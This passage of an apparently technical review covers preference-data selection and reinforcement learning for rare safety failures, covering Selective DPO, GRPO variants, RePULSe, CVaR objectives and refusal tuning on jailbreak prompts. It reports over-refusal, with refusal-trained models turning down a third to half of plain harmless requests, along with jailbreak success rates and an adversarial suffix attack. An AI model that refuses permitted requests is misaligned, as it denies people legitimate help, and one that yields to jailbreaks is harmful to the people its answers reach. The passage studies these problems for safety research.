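Gao and colleagues went further and left out the hardest pairs. They measured difficulty on held-out pairs so that the score wouldn't depend on the order in which pairs came up in training. They scored each pair by its *learned step*, the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measured this for 300 pairs in 40 runs, training each of four models on ten different subsets. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

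Computing the learned step takes a lot of compute because it requires testing the model after every update. Gao and colleagues used *validation loss* as a substitute that takes less. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and computed each model's DPO loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. This average had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step.

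They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla mix. They compared training each model on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Training on only the easiest pairs gave the best win rates for all four models on both datasets, and the order hardly mattered once the hard pairs were removed.

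Wrong labels were one possible explanation. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs didn't help, but this is a weak test. If 30% of those labels were wrong before the reversal, 70% were wrong after it, so the result suggests only that fewer than about half were wrong originally. A better test reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's rankings. This raised the win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama, far less than dropping the hard half did. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into the easy-to-hard order didn't remove the problem either.

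Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. On the Argilla data, training worked best on the easiest 64% of pairs for a model with 3 billion parameters, the easiest 71% for one with 7 billion and the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. If the trend continues, there would be little reason to drop any pairs when training much larger models, but the experiment included no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

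Selective DPO trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama, which are the paper's headline gains of 9 to 16 points. Some of the improvement came from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

### What the win rate leaves out

These win rates come from general instructions, so a rare failure barely affects them. If eight of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were dangerous requests and the model handled all eight badly, its win rate would fall by at most one point. Selective DPO could lose that point and still show a 15-point gain for Mistral.

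The paper's appendix shows that a model can improve on average while losing a skill, though it doesn't test for harmful responses. Mistral solved 40.7% of a set of grade-school math problems before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models also scored lower on math with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score fell because math pairs were often among the difficult ones they had dropped, and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the automatic scorer didn't accept. When they added the next-hardest tenth of the data, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6%.

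Something similar could happen with refusals. In a general preference dataset, people usually prefer the fuller and more helpful answer. Suppose 60,000 pairs include 300 where they prefer a refusal. A model trained on half of the data would train on about 150 of these and nearly 30,000 pairs that mostly teach it to answer, so it may well rank the harmful answer higher in the held-out refusal pairs. Those pairs would then have a high validation loss, and Selective DPO would drop many of them. Reducible loss has the same weakness, and it made rare classes of images look unlearnable. This remains a guess because nobody appears to have checked how many safety pairs Selective DPO drops, but counting the dropped pairs by topic would be easy.

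TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the closest either paper comes to a safety test. Compared with DPO, Selective DPO lowered the score by 1 to 2 points for three of its four models and raised it by 3 for the fourth. FocalPO raised it by 2 and 3 points for its two models. A model that scores well on TruthfulQA may still explain how to make a poison, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs fuller testing for safety and harmfulness.

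### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) made the opposite choice in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, including any negative ones. They computed the margins with a model already trained with DPO. A low margin means a high DPO loss, so their score would rank pairs in the same order as validation loss if both used the same scoring model.

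On all four datasets tested, a Llama model trained with DPO on the hardest tenth of the preference pairs had a higher win rate than one trained on a random tenth. On the Skywork dataset, for example, the length-adjusted win rates were 20.6% for the hardest tenth, 19.6% for a random tenth and 18.1% for the full set.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. The next table shows how often these models scored the better response higher on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

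| Training data | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 82.2% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that hard pairs contain useful information about safety. However, the result is an average over test pairs, and it measures only the reward model. Even if the reward model recognizes a harmful answer, the chat model may still write one. The advantage also depended on having enough data. Safety accuracy fell to 61.8% when only 5% of SHP was kept.

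Hard pairs didn't help with everything. On the reasoning part of the test, the Skywork model scored 83.5% when trained on all the data and 61.4% when trained on the hardest tenth. Training on a random tenth gave 63.4%, so most of the drop came from having less data.

The two papers conflict less directly than they seem to. Qi and colleagues beat a version of Selective DPO, the method by Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as choosing pairs by margin and reward-model uncertainty, while Selective DPO uses validation loss. They also started from a different model and kept a tenth of the data, where Gao and colleagues kept half. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train the same starting model on easy and hard subsets of equal size, chosen with the same score.

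### Adjusting for uncertainty

A team can't tell from a low margin whether a pair is mislabeled or the model is wrong, so another approach uses outside information. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on overlapping parts of Anthropic's dataset and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed about a response. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, with several versions of DPO that use this measure.

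One version adds the uncertainty of both responses to the margin, which always reduces the pair's weight. Giving uncertain pairs less weight raised the average reward over 500 test prompts from −0.001 with DPO to between 0.028 and 0.042, depending on the strength of the penalty. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses, the average reward fell from −0.271 to between −0.289 and −0.559, though the smallest of these declines is within the margin of error.

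Their best version, which used a medium penalty, improved both figures, to 0.099 overall and −0.083 on the ambiguous prompts. It multiplies each response's implied reward by a factor that grows with uncertainty. Houliston and colleagues say this weakens the updates on uncertain pairs, but their formula does so only once the model ranks the pair correctly by a good margin. If the factor is 1.3 for both responses, the weight at m = 2 falls from 0.12 to 0.09, while the weight at m = −2 rises from 0.88 to 1.21. The method works like a larger β for uncertain pairs, so it strengthens the updates on those the model ranks wrongly.

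The evidence is weak because the same reward models supplied both the uncertainty estimates and the final scores, and they agreed with people on only 67% of test pairs. Ambiguous prompts are also not necessarily high-stakes. Still, the results do not support simply shrinking the updates on wrongly ranked pairs.

### Noise, or the pairs safety most needs

One view is that the hardest pairs are mostly noise or beyond the model's capacity, and that training is better without them. Examples from Gao and colleagues support this. In one of the three Argilla pairs with the highest validation loss, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the "preferred" response adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected one just punctuates the sentence. A second of the three is mislabeled too. Pairs of medium difficulty have correct labels but require skills such as adding large numbers or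 translating Japanese into Filipino.

On the other reading, the hard pairs include those in which the model ranks a dangerous answer higher, and dropping them leaves that ranking uncorrected. Mistral's math score shows that a filter can remove most of the training on one kind of task without anyone intending it. Pang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs made DPO perform worse on tests of trustworthiness.

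Which pairs a filter removes depends on how it defines difficulty. Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if a judge gave its two responses similar scores. By that definition, a refusal paired with a usable poison recipe is easy, since any competent judge would score them far apart. But the same pair may be one of the hardest in the set when difficulty is measured by validation loss. A filter on judge scores is therefore less likely to remove clear-cut safety pairs than a filter on the model's own loss.

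The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building safety pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt, having a judge score them from 1 to 5, and pairing the best with the worst. The team kept a pair only if the two scores differed by at least 1 and the best response scored above 3. Requiring a score above 3 keeps the model from learning to prefer a response that is merely less bad. It also discards every prompt for which no sampled response was safe enough, and these are likely to be the prompts the model handles worst.

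A team can keep such a prompt and replace the response. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of preferred responses for safety pairs. Refusals written by people were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. The developers then used the system prompt, a standing instruction, to have the model write its own refusals, and training on those avoided both problems. This fits the theorem by Chen and colleagues, since a refusal in the model's own words should start with a smaller c and need a smaller change to become more probable than the harmful answer. Some of the difficulty of a safety pair therefore comes from the wording of its preferred response, which a team can change while still teaching the model to refuse.

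Another option is to change the loss. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the easier pairs in UltraFeedback, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the 7,387 hardest pairs. This beat DPO on general chat tests. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the preferred response, so it avoids likelihood displacement on those pairs. However, it doesn't teach the model what was wrong with the rejected response.

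The exemption suggested earlier for checked high-stakes cases also makes sense for any filter based on the model's own loss. Rewriting preferred responses to which the model assigns very low probability is also worthwhile. To test whether the exemption is necessary, a team could train one copy of a model with Selective DPO and another on the same data plus the safety pairs that Selective DPO dropped. The team could then sample both copies many times on new dangerous requests and compare their failure rates, which the win rates above don't measure.

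## Reinforcement learning when failures have become rare

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on responses collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so a failure it rarely produces gets little correction.

### How the push fades

Suppose a model can answer a prompt only safely or harmfully, and q is its failure rate. If a safe response earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one 0, the average reinforcement learning step widens the gap between the two logits in proportion to q(1 − q). Fine-tuning on a safe demonstration would widen it in proportion to q. These values are nearly equal when failures are rare. On a prompt that the model fails 95% of the time, the value is 0.95 for fine-tuning but only 0.0475 for reinforcement learning, because the model rarely samples a safe response to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore widens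 the gap most when the failure rate is near one half and little when it is near 0 or 1.

The push also weakens as training succeeds. In this two-answer model, if lowering the failure rate from 10% to 1% takes 100 steps, lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 950 more. Fine-tuning slows similarly, but it doesn't require the model to sample the failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that an unsampled failure can still become less likely, either because raising the probability of other responses lowers the failure's, or because training against a similar response generalizes to it.

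### Groups without contrast

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

In a group with seven safe responses and one failure, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each safe response gets +0.38, so GRPO pushes strongly against a failure once it appears. If all eight responses are safe, every advantage is zero and the group gives no update.

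*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of a GRPO step on a prompt is the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a term for the contrast between good and bad responses. The last column below uses this result to compare the average step at different failure rates, assuming the contrast term is the same at every rate.

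| Failure rate | Groups of eight with at least one failure | Average step, relative to a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Two variants of GRPO treat these groups differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group with one failure produces an update only 44% as large as an evenly split group does, compared with 66% under GRPO. DAPO discards groups whose responses all get the same reward, so they don't take up space in the batch, but the team still has to find the failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 responses, or 125 groups of eight, to get one group with a failure.

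Groups in which every response is unsafe have no contrast either. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when GRPO was used to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. A prompt with a 92% failure rate would produce such a group about half the time. On difficult harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high during training while the unsafe responses became more varied. This probably happened because making the sampled failures less likely moved some of their probability to other failures. The proposed remedy adds a safe reference response when a group provides no signal. This helps with prompts the model almost always fails, but not with those it almost never fails, because they already produce plenty of safe responses.

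### Training a second model to find failures

Zhao and colleagues address the rare failures with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model to produce low-reward responses, then lowers the probability that the main model gives them. The second model's target is a distribution T over responses y to a prompt,

T(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(−b × r(y)),

where π(y) is the main model's probability for y, r(y) is the reward and b sets how strongly T favors low rewards. A response has a high probability under T if it is both bad and reasonably likely. The main model then moves in the direction

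average over y from π of (r(y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y) − c × average over y from T of ∇ log π(y).

The first average is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the average reward as a typical baseline. The second average lowers the probability of the bad responses, and c sets its weight. The second model only approximates T, so its samples are reweighted to correct for the difference. This model keeps training as the main model changes, with an objective that encourages it to cover many kinds of bad response instead of just one.

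Suppose safe responses get a reward of 5, failures get −5, and b is 1. If the main model fails once in 1,000 responses, failures make up 96% of T, so nearly every sample from a good second model is useful. If the main model fails once in a million responses, failures still make up about 2% of T.

A simpler version of T includes only responses whose reward is below a threshold. The second average is then exactly the gradient of log q, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowers q itself. In the two-answer model, the push from this term is 1 − q, which stays close to 1 as failures become rare, so each further tenfold reduction in q takes about the same number of steps. But a prompt that fails once in a billion responses gets as much of this push as one that fails once in a thousand. The exponential version reduces this problem because its push fades when failures become a small part of T.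 It also worked better in a limited comparison, and Zhao and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

Their toy experiment used DistilGPT2, a very small language model, with a single prompt, "This man is a", and responses of at most two tokens. They counted a response as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad response instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

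They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted a response as bad if its reward was below a strict cutoff, chosen so that most responses below it were plainly bad. RePULSe offered a better tradeoff between average performance and the rate of bad responses than ordinary reinforcement learning, though for the smaller model the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad responses. It also did better than a version that had no second model and instead reweighted the main model's own samples. In a separate test on ten prompts, RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate of an automated attack that added a suffix designed to draw out a bad response. The attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 samples was bad.

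Each RePULSe step needs samples from two models, so it takes roughly twice the computing time. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still performed better because both models were close to the point where more training would help little. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, training took longer to level off, and ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

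These results support the mechanism but provide little evidence about very rare failures. Each test of the larger model used 10,000 responses, and even if none were bad, the true rate could still be 0.03%. The same reward model guided the training and identified the bad responses, so neither step would catch a harmful response that it scored highly. Zhao and colleagues add that a well-trained starting model may fail so rarely that the second model has little to learn from. If the second model does learn well, it will be good at generating harmful responses, and a team would have to protect it from theft or misuse.

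### Rare successes and rare failures

Sampling can also miss rare good responses. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied math problems that a model can solve in several ways. If the model's success rate is s and one unusual kind of correct solution has probability t, the chance that a group of N responses contains both right and wrong answers but misses that kind of solution is

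(1 − t)^N − (s − t)^N − (1 − s)^N.

For s = 50% and t = 1%, the probability that a group produces an update but doesn't include the unusual solution is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Groups of two often have no contrast, so they produce fewer updates. Very large groups usually include the unusual solution. Groups of eight almost always produce an update but usually don't include the unusual solution, so training strengthens the common solutions and can make the unusual one less likely.

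The same formula works for failures if s is the total failure rate and t is the rate of one severe kind. Suppose a model gives a mildly bad response to a prompt 19.9% of the time and a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. Then 82% of groups of eight responses contain a mild failure but no dangerous one, so training on them corrects the mild failure without an example of the dangerous one. The dangerous response may still become less likely as probability moves to the sampled safe responses. That shift is useful here, although it is harmful when the missed response is a correct solution.

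F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, a factor based on focal loss, to protect unusual solutions. This makes updates smaller on prompts the model usually gets right. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the factor raised the average share of math problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Plyusov and colleagues also added it to two other GRPO variants, raising the same measure by 3.2 points with DAPO and 3.6 points with CISPO.

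In safety training, the same factor can wrongly shrink the steps from rare failures. A group with seven safe responses and one failure has a success rate of 7/8, so its factor is 1/8 when γ = 1. A group with one safe response and seven failures has a factor of 7/8. GRPO gives the two groups steps of the same size, while F-GRPO makes the step for the group with one failure seven times smaller. Under GRPO, the average step on a prompt with a 1% failure rate is 5.6% of the average step on a prompt with a 50% failure rate. Under F-GRPO, it is 1.5%. A team that uses F-GRPO to emphasize hard prompts could train too little on rare failures on easy prompts, even if those failures are the most dangerous. Leaving out the factor for high-stakes prompts would avoid this.

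*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its objective weights rewards in inverse proportion to the model's probability of reaching them. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a prompt with a 5% chance of a safe response gets a weight of 20, and one with a 99% chance gets 1.01. This could help the model learn to answer safely on prompts where it almost never does, but it would barely affect failures that are already rare.

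### Choosing difficult prompts

A team can also change the emphasis by choosing which prompts to sample from. In experiments by Pikus and colleagues, training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best. The share of training steps with contrast accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in improvement across models and problem selections.

The advantage of hard problems depended on how good the model already was. Llama-3.1-8B started at a much lower accuracy than the other models, and even its easiest tenth gave contrast in 21% of steps. Training on that tenth raised its accuracy by 36.5 points, compared with 40.3 for the hardest tenth. For Qwen3-4B, the two gains differed by 31 points.

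In another experiment, Pikus and colleagues separated the problems that the model solved less than 25% of the time from the rest. Qwen3-4B scored 84% on the grade-school test after training on only these problems, 77% after training on all the problems, and 68% after training on an equal number from the rest. In this case, adding problems that the model could already solve lowered the score.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got a less favorable result on harder material in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on separate groups of competition problems, sorted by how often the model solved them. Accuracy on the training problems rose clearly for the easy groups and hardly at all for the hard ones. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

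| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved the model's ability to find at least one solution, while training on easy problems reduced it. But when Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048, average accuracy on MATH-500 declined. The model kept getting better at problems it could not solve before training, but forgot how to solve some of the easier ones.

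One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has, so the model improves quickly on familiar problems, while hard problems need deeper changes that can disrupt existing skills. An experiment tested part of this hypothesis with a small image classifier that had seen some digits much more often than others. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but the loss on the common ones rose steadily.

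In both papers, the useful prompts are those on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. This should carry over to safety, because the calculation over each group of attempts is the same whatever the subject. But safety needs a different measure of success, because one dangerous answer in 128 attempts can be unacceptable, whereas one correct answer in 128 can be valuable in mathematics. If a model's failure rate on an easy prompt rises from 0.1% to 1%, its average score falls by less than a percentage point, but it fails ten times as often. An amount of forgetting that would be minor in mathematics may therefore be serious in safety training.

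### Losing prompts the model had mastered

Forgetting can also happen when the training set still contains the easy prompts. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call a prompt mastered if every response in its group is correct. Such a group gives no update, so training stops reinforcing the correct responses while updates from other prompts keep changing the model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about images with GRPO, accuracy on validation problems leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

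They later sampled new responses to prompts the model had mastered during training. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), some of the new responses were wrong. The model hadn't necessarily forgotten how to answer those prompts, because a low but constant error rate could produce a similar figure. With groups of eight responses, the default in their experiments, prompts with a constant error rate of 3% would look mastered 78% of the time, and 22% of the prompts that looked mastered would then show an error in the next group.

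Another experiment is better evidence of forgetting. Qin and colleagues started from the same saved model and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay. The model got fewer prompts entirely right after a delay, and the gap grew as the delay increased from 5 to 40 steps. Luck in the original sampling would affect both schedules equally.

The proposed remedy, ReMind, puts a quarter of the newly mastered prompts in a queue. Every fifth step, prompts from the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch. If all the new responses to a prompt are correct, it leaves the queue. If some are wrong, the responses differ in correctness again, so they contribute to the update, and the prompt goes to the back of the queue. These reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts. Average accuracy on eight image-and-text tests rose from 60.3% with GRPO to 64.1% with reviews. Raising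 the share of reviews to 4% or 10% brought no further gain.

A safety team could use the same kind of queue for prompts that the model handles, but a review of eight responses would often miss a small decline. If the failure rate on a prompt rose from near zero to 1%, the eight responses would include a failure only 7.7% of the time, and a clean result would remove the prompt from the queue. High-stakes prompts should therefore stay in the queue after a clean review, and some reviews should use several hundred responses. Reviews of that size are practical for a short list of prompts, but not for the whole training set.

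### Training on the worst responses

Risk-averse methods change the training objective. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) optimizes CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of results. The method samples a batch of responses and scores each by its reward, adjusted by the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It trains on the whole batch at first, so that the model also learns from good responses, then gradually narrows the selection to the lowest-scoring fraction α.

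The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity, then tested it on the most negative or toxic prompts from a random sample of 5,000. On the reviews, the average sentiment score for these prompts was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with their method, though results varied considerably between runs. Toxicity also fell on both sets of comments. The text became somewhat less fluent, especially with a smaller α. The model could also contradict the prompt, as when it continued a review that called a film awful by saying how fantastic it was.

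The "tail" in these tests consisted of difficult prompts, and the scores were averages over the responses to them. A model could score well and still give a dangerous answer to an ordinary question once in a thousand attempts. Similarly, when training selects the worst responses from a mixed batch, the hardest prompts can supply most of them. A rare failure on an easy prompt will usually be selected if the model samples it, but CVaR doesn't make the model more likely to sample it. When training focuses on the worst 0.1% of responses to a prompt, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain one.

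In their work on risk-conditioned tuning, Liu and colleagues make α an input to the model, so users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. They compared this model with models trained at a single value of α. The next table gives their harmfulness results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. Higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
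|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, led to much worse results in the tail. Training at α = 0.1 improved the tail without making the broader average worse. On movie reviews, however, the model with α fixed at 0.1 scored higher than the one fixed at 0.9 on the worst 20% (0.66 versus 0.29) but lower on the worst 80% (0.79 versus 0.89), although the differences between runs were large. Whether improving the tail reduces average performance therefore seems to depend on the task. None of the main tests measured a tail smaller than a tenth of the responses.

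### Comparing whole distributions

CVaR requires a team to choose one part of the distribution. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stricter standard, first-order stochastic dominance. A new model meets this standard if, when its harm scores and a reference model's are each sorted from lowest to highest, its score is no higher than the reference model's at any point in the order. Its average and its CVaR are then also no higher than the reference model's, whatever the value of α.

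This standard is hard to optimize directly, so their method, RAD, uses a looser requirement. It adds up the improvements at all points in the order and requires the total to reach a set amount. A worse tail doesn't reduce that total. In the first section's example of 100 cases, training lowered 95 harm scores from 4 to 2 and raised each of the other five by 20. The improvements average 1.9 points over all 100, so they would meet a required average of 1.5 even though the worst cases became much worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds fully only when no part of the distribution gets worse.

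A team can guard against this by giving more weight to the worst outcomes. If only the worst 5% count, the same example shows no improvement and fails the requirement.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several such weightings and compared it with Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score. Responses to the test prompts were safe 55% of the time before reinforcement learning, 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with RAD using equal weights, and 97% with RAD using a CVaR weighting. The CVaR version had a better harm score than Safe RLHF in the tail but a worse one on average, so a comparison of averages alone would have favored Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's responses were also less helpful according to the reward model.

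The same model that scored harm during training also judged these responses. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, an independent judge rated the CVaR version's response better than Safe RLHF's 28.6% of the time, worse 24.9% of the time and tied the rest of the time. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the advantage on new kinds of requests is uncertain. Some other weightings that emphasized the tail did slightly better.

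### Wrong scores in the tail

Training on the lowest-scoring responses also increases the share of scoring errors in the data. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives very low scores to some harmless responses, and these make up 1% of ordinary training data. If training uses only the lowest-scoring 5%, they make up 20%. Many of them could be frank medical answers or violent fiction, and training against them would teach the model to refuse such requests.

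Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyze a version of this problem in which an adversary reverses some of the human preference labels. CVaR gives the tail up to 1/α times its usual weight, which also magnifies any errors there. They derive an upper bound on how much performance a learner loses during training. The term in the bound for reversed labels grows in proportion to 1/α, while the term for ordinary uncertainty grows only with the square root of 1/α. Moving from the plain average to α = 0.05 multiplies the first term by 20 and the second by about 4.5. These numbers are not predictions for language models, because the analysis assumes a linear reward and actual losses may be well below the bound.

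Ni and Lai limit the damage from wrong labels by giving less weight to comparisons unlike those the learner has seen, where a wrong label has the most influence. This reduced the losses in simulations with four kinds of attack. But comparisons about a rare kind of harm may also look unfamiliar, so in safety training the rule could reduce the influence of correct labels that the model especially needs.

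Checking the scores is a more direct remedy, and it takes less work when only the selected responses need checking. If a team samples 10,000 responses and trains on the worst 5%, only 500 can affect that update, and people could read all of them or a random sample. This would catch harmless responses with low scores but miss harmful responses with high scores, which are never selected. Reviewers should therefore also read some of the responses that the reward model rated as safe, especially on high-stakes prompts.

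## Teaching refusal from the hardest prompts

In refusal tuning, a team can search for prompts that draw harmful responses before training and pair each one with a safe response, rather than wait for the model to produce a rare failure during training. Gupta and colleagues did this to test whether a model learns more from the prompts it fails most often than from others it sometimes fails.

### The hardest half against a random half

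They started with the 2,388 prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes failed. They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts, beginning with the highest failure rates, another on a random half, and a control copy on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its own pool of 2,488 prompts. Each harmful prompt had the same target response in every run, so the hardest-half and random-half runs differed only in which prompts the model saw and in what order.

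Two more runs alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of look-alikes, harmless requests that use the same kind of role-play or hypothetical. The target for each look-alike was a response in which the model had complied.

The training prompts came from a collection called WildJailbreak. The next table shows how often new test attacks from the same collection succeeded, and how often the models refused look-alikes and plain harmless requests.

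| Training | 8B: attacks that succeed | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain requests refused | 3B: attacks that succeed | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
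| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without look-alikes, the choice of prompts hardly mattered. Models trained on either half refused almost anything that resembled an attack, and about a third to a half of plain requests too. The control run shows that the harmful prompts caused most of these refusals. Training on harmless prompts alone still cut successful attacks on the 3B model from 20.1% to 11.8%, so part of its improvement did not depend on safety data.

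With look-alikes in the mix, training on the hardest half prevented more harmful responses than training on the random half, but caused more wrong refusals. For the 8B model, it prevented 28 more harmful responses per 1,000 attacks and caused 190 more refusals per 1,000 look-alikes. If attacks and look-alikes were equally common, that would be about seven extra wrong refusals for each extra harmful response prevented, or about four for the 3B model. If look-alikes were 100 times as common as attacks, it would be nearly 700 for the 8B model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the prevented responses would have done.

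A team could also make a model stricter by training on random prompts with fewer look-alikes. The experiment didn't include such a run, but its results allow a rough comparison. Suppose a team sends each prompt at random to one of the two 8B copies trained on random halves, one with look-alikes and one without. If the odds are set so that 5.1% of attacks succeed, the pair will refuse 58% of look-alikes. The copy trained on the hardest half and look-alikes refused 49% at the same attack success rate. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives 75% for the pair and 66% for the hardest-half copy. On attacks and look-alikes from a second collection, WildGuardMix, the hardest-half copy's advantage shrinks to 3 points for the 8B model and 2 for the 3B. So the hard prompts did slightly more than make the models stricter, although a single model trained on random prompts with a well-chosen share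 of look-alikes might do better than the pair.

The 8B model's gains from mixed training also didn't carry over well to WildGuardMix. Attacks from that collection succeeded 3.2% of the time before training. After training with look-alikes, they succeeded 2.9% of the time with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half. The 3B model improved in both cases, from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

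The comparison probably understates the effect of difficulty, because a random half includes about half of the hardest prompts. The 8B model had failed about 38% of the time on the hardest half and 21% on a random half, judging by the midpoints of the ranges that Gupta and colleagues publish. Comparing training on the hardest half with training on the easiest half would have given a sharper contrast.

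### What the experiment leaves out

Gupta and colleagues had to drop only five prompts for the 8B model and eight for the 3B, because 64 attempts nearly always produce at least one safe response to imitate. With fewer attempts, many more prompts can be lost. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) told a model to refuse about 40,000 harmful prompts, with one attempt at each. An automatic judge found no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of them. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced that to 0.20%. A team that silently drops prompts without an accepted refusal may lose many of the cases where training is most needed.

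The hardest half also leaves out the 1,194 prompts on which the 8B model failed least often. By the same midpoints, these account for only about a tenth of all the failures in the pool, so excluding them makes sense if every failure does equal harm. But this also excludes a prompt that draws a usable poison recipe once in 64 attempts.

The tests would also miss most failures of this kind. Gupta and colleagues generated one response per test prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the first token decides the outcome, and the safe opening has a probability of 0.6 and the harmful one 0.4, the prompt counts as safe. An attack success rate of 2.1% is the share of prompts whose greedy response was harmful. It doesn't measure how often the model would fail on the other 97.9% when an application samples responses at random.

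Each result comes from a single training run on one family of models. A gap of one percentage point, such as 2.1% versus 3.1%, could be due to chance.

### Hard harmless cases

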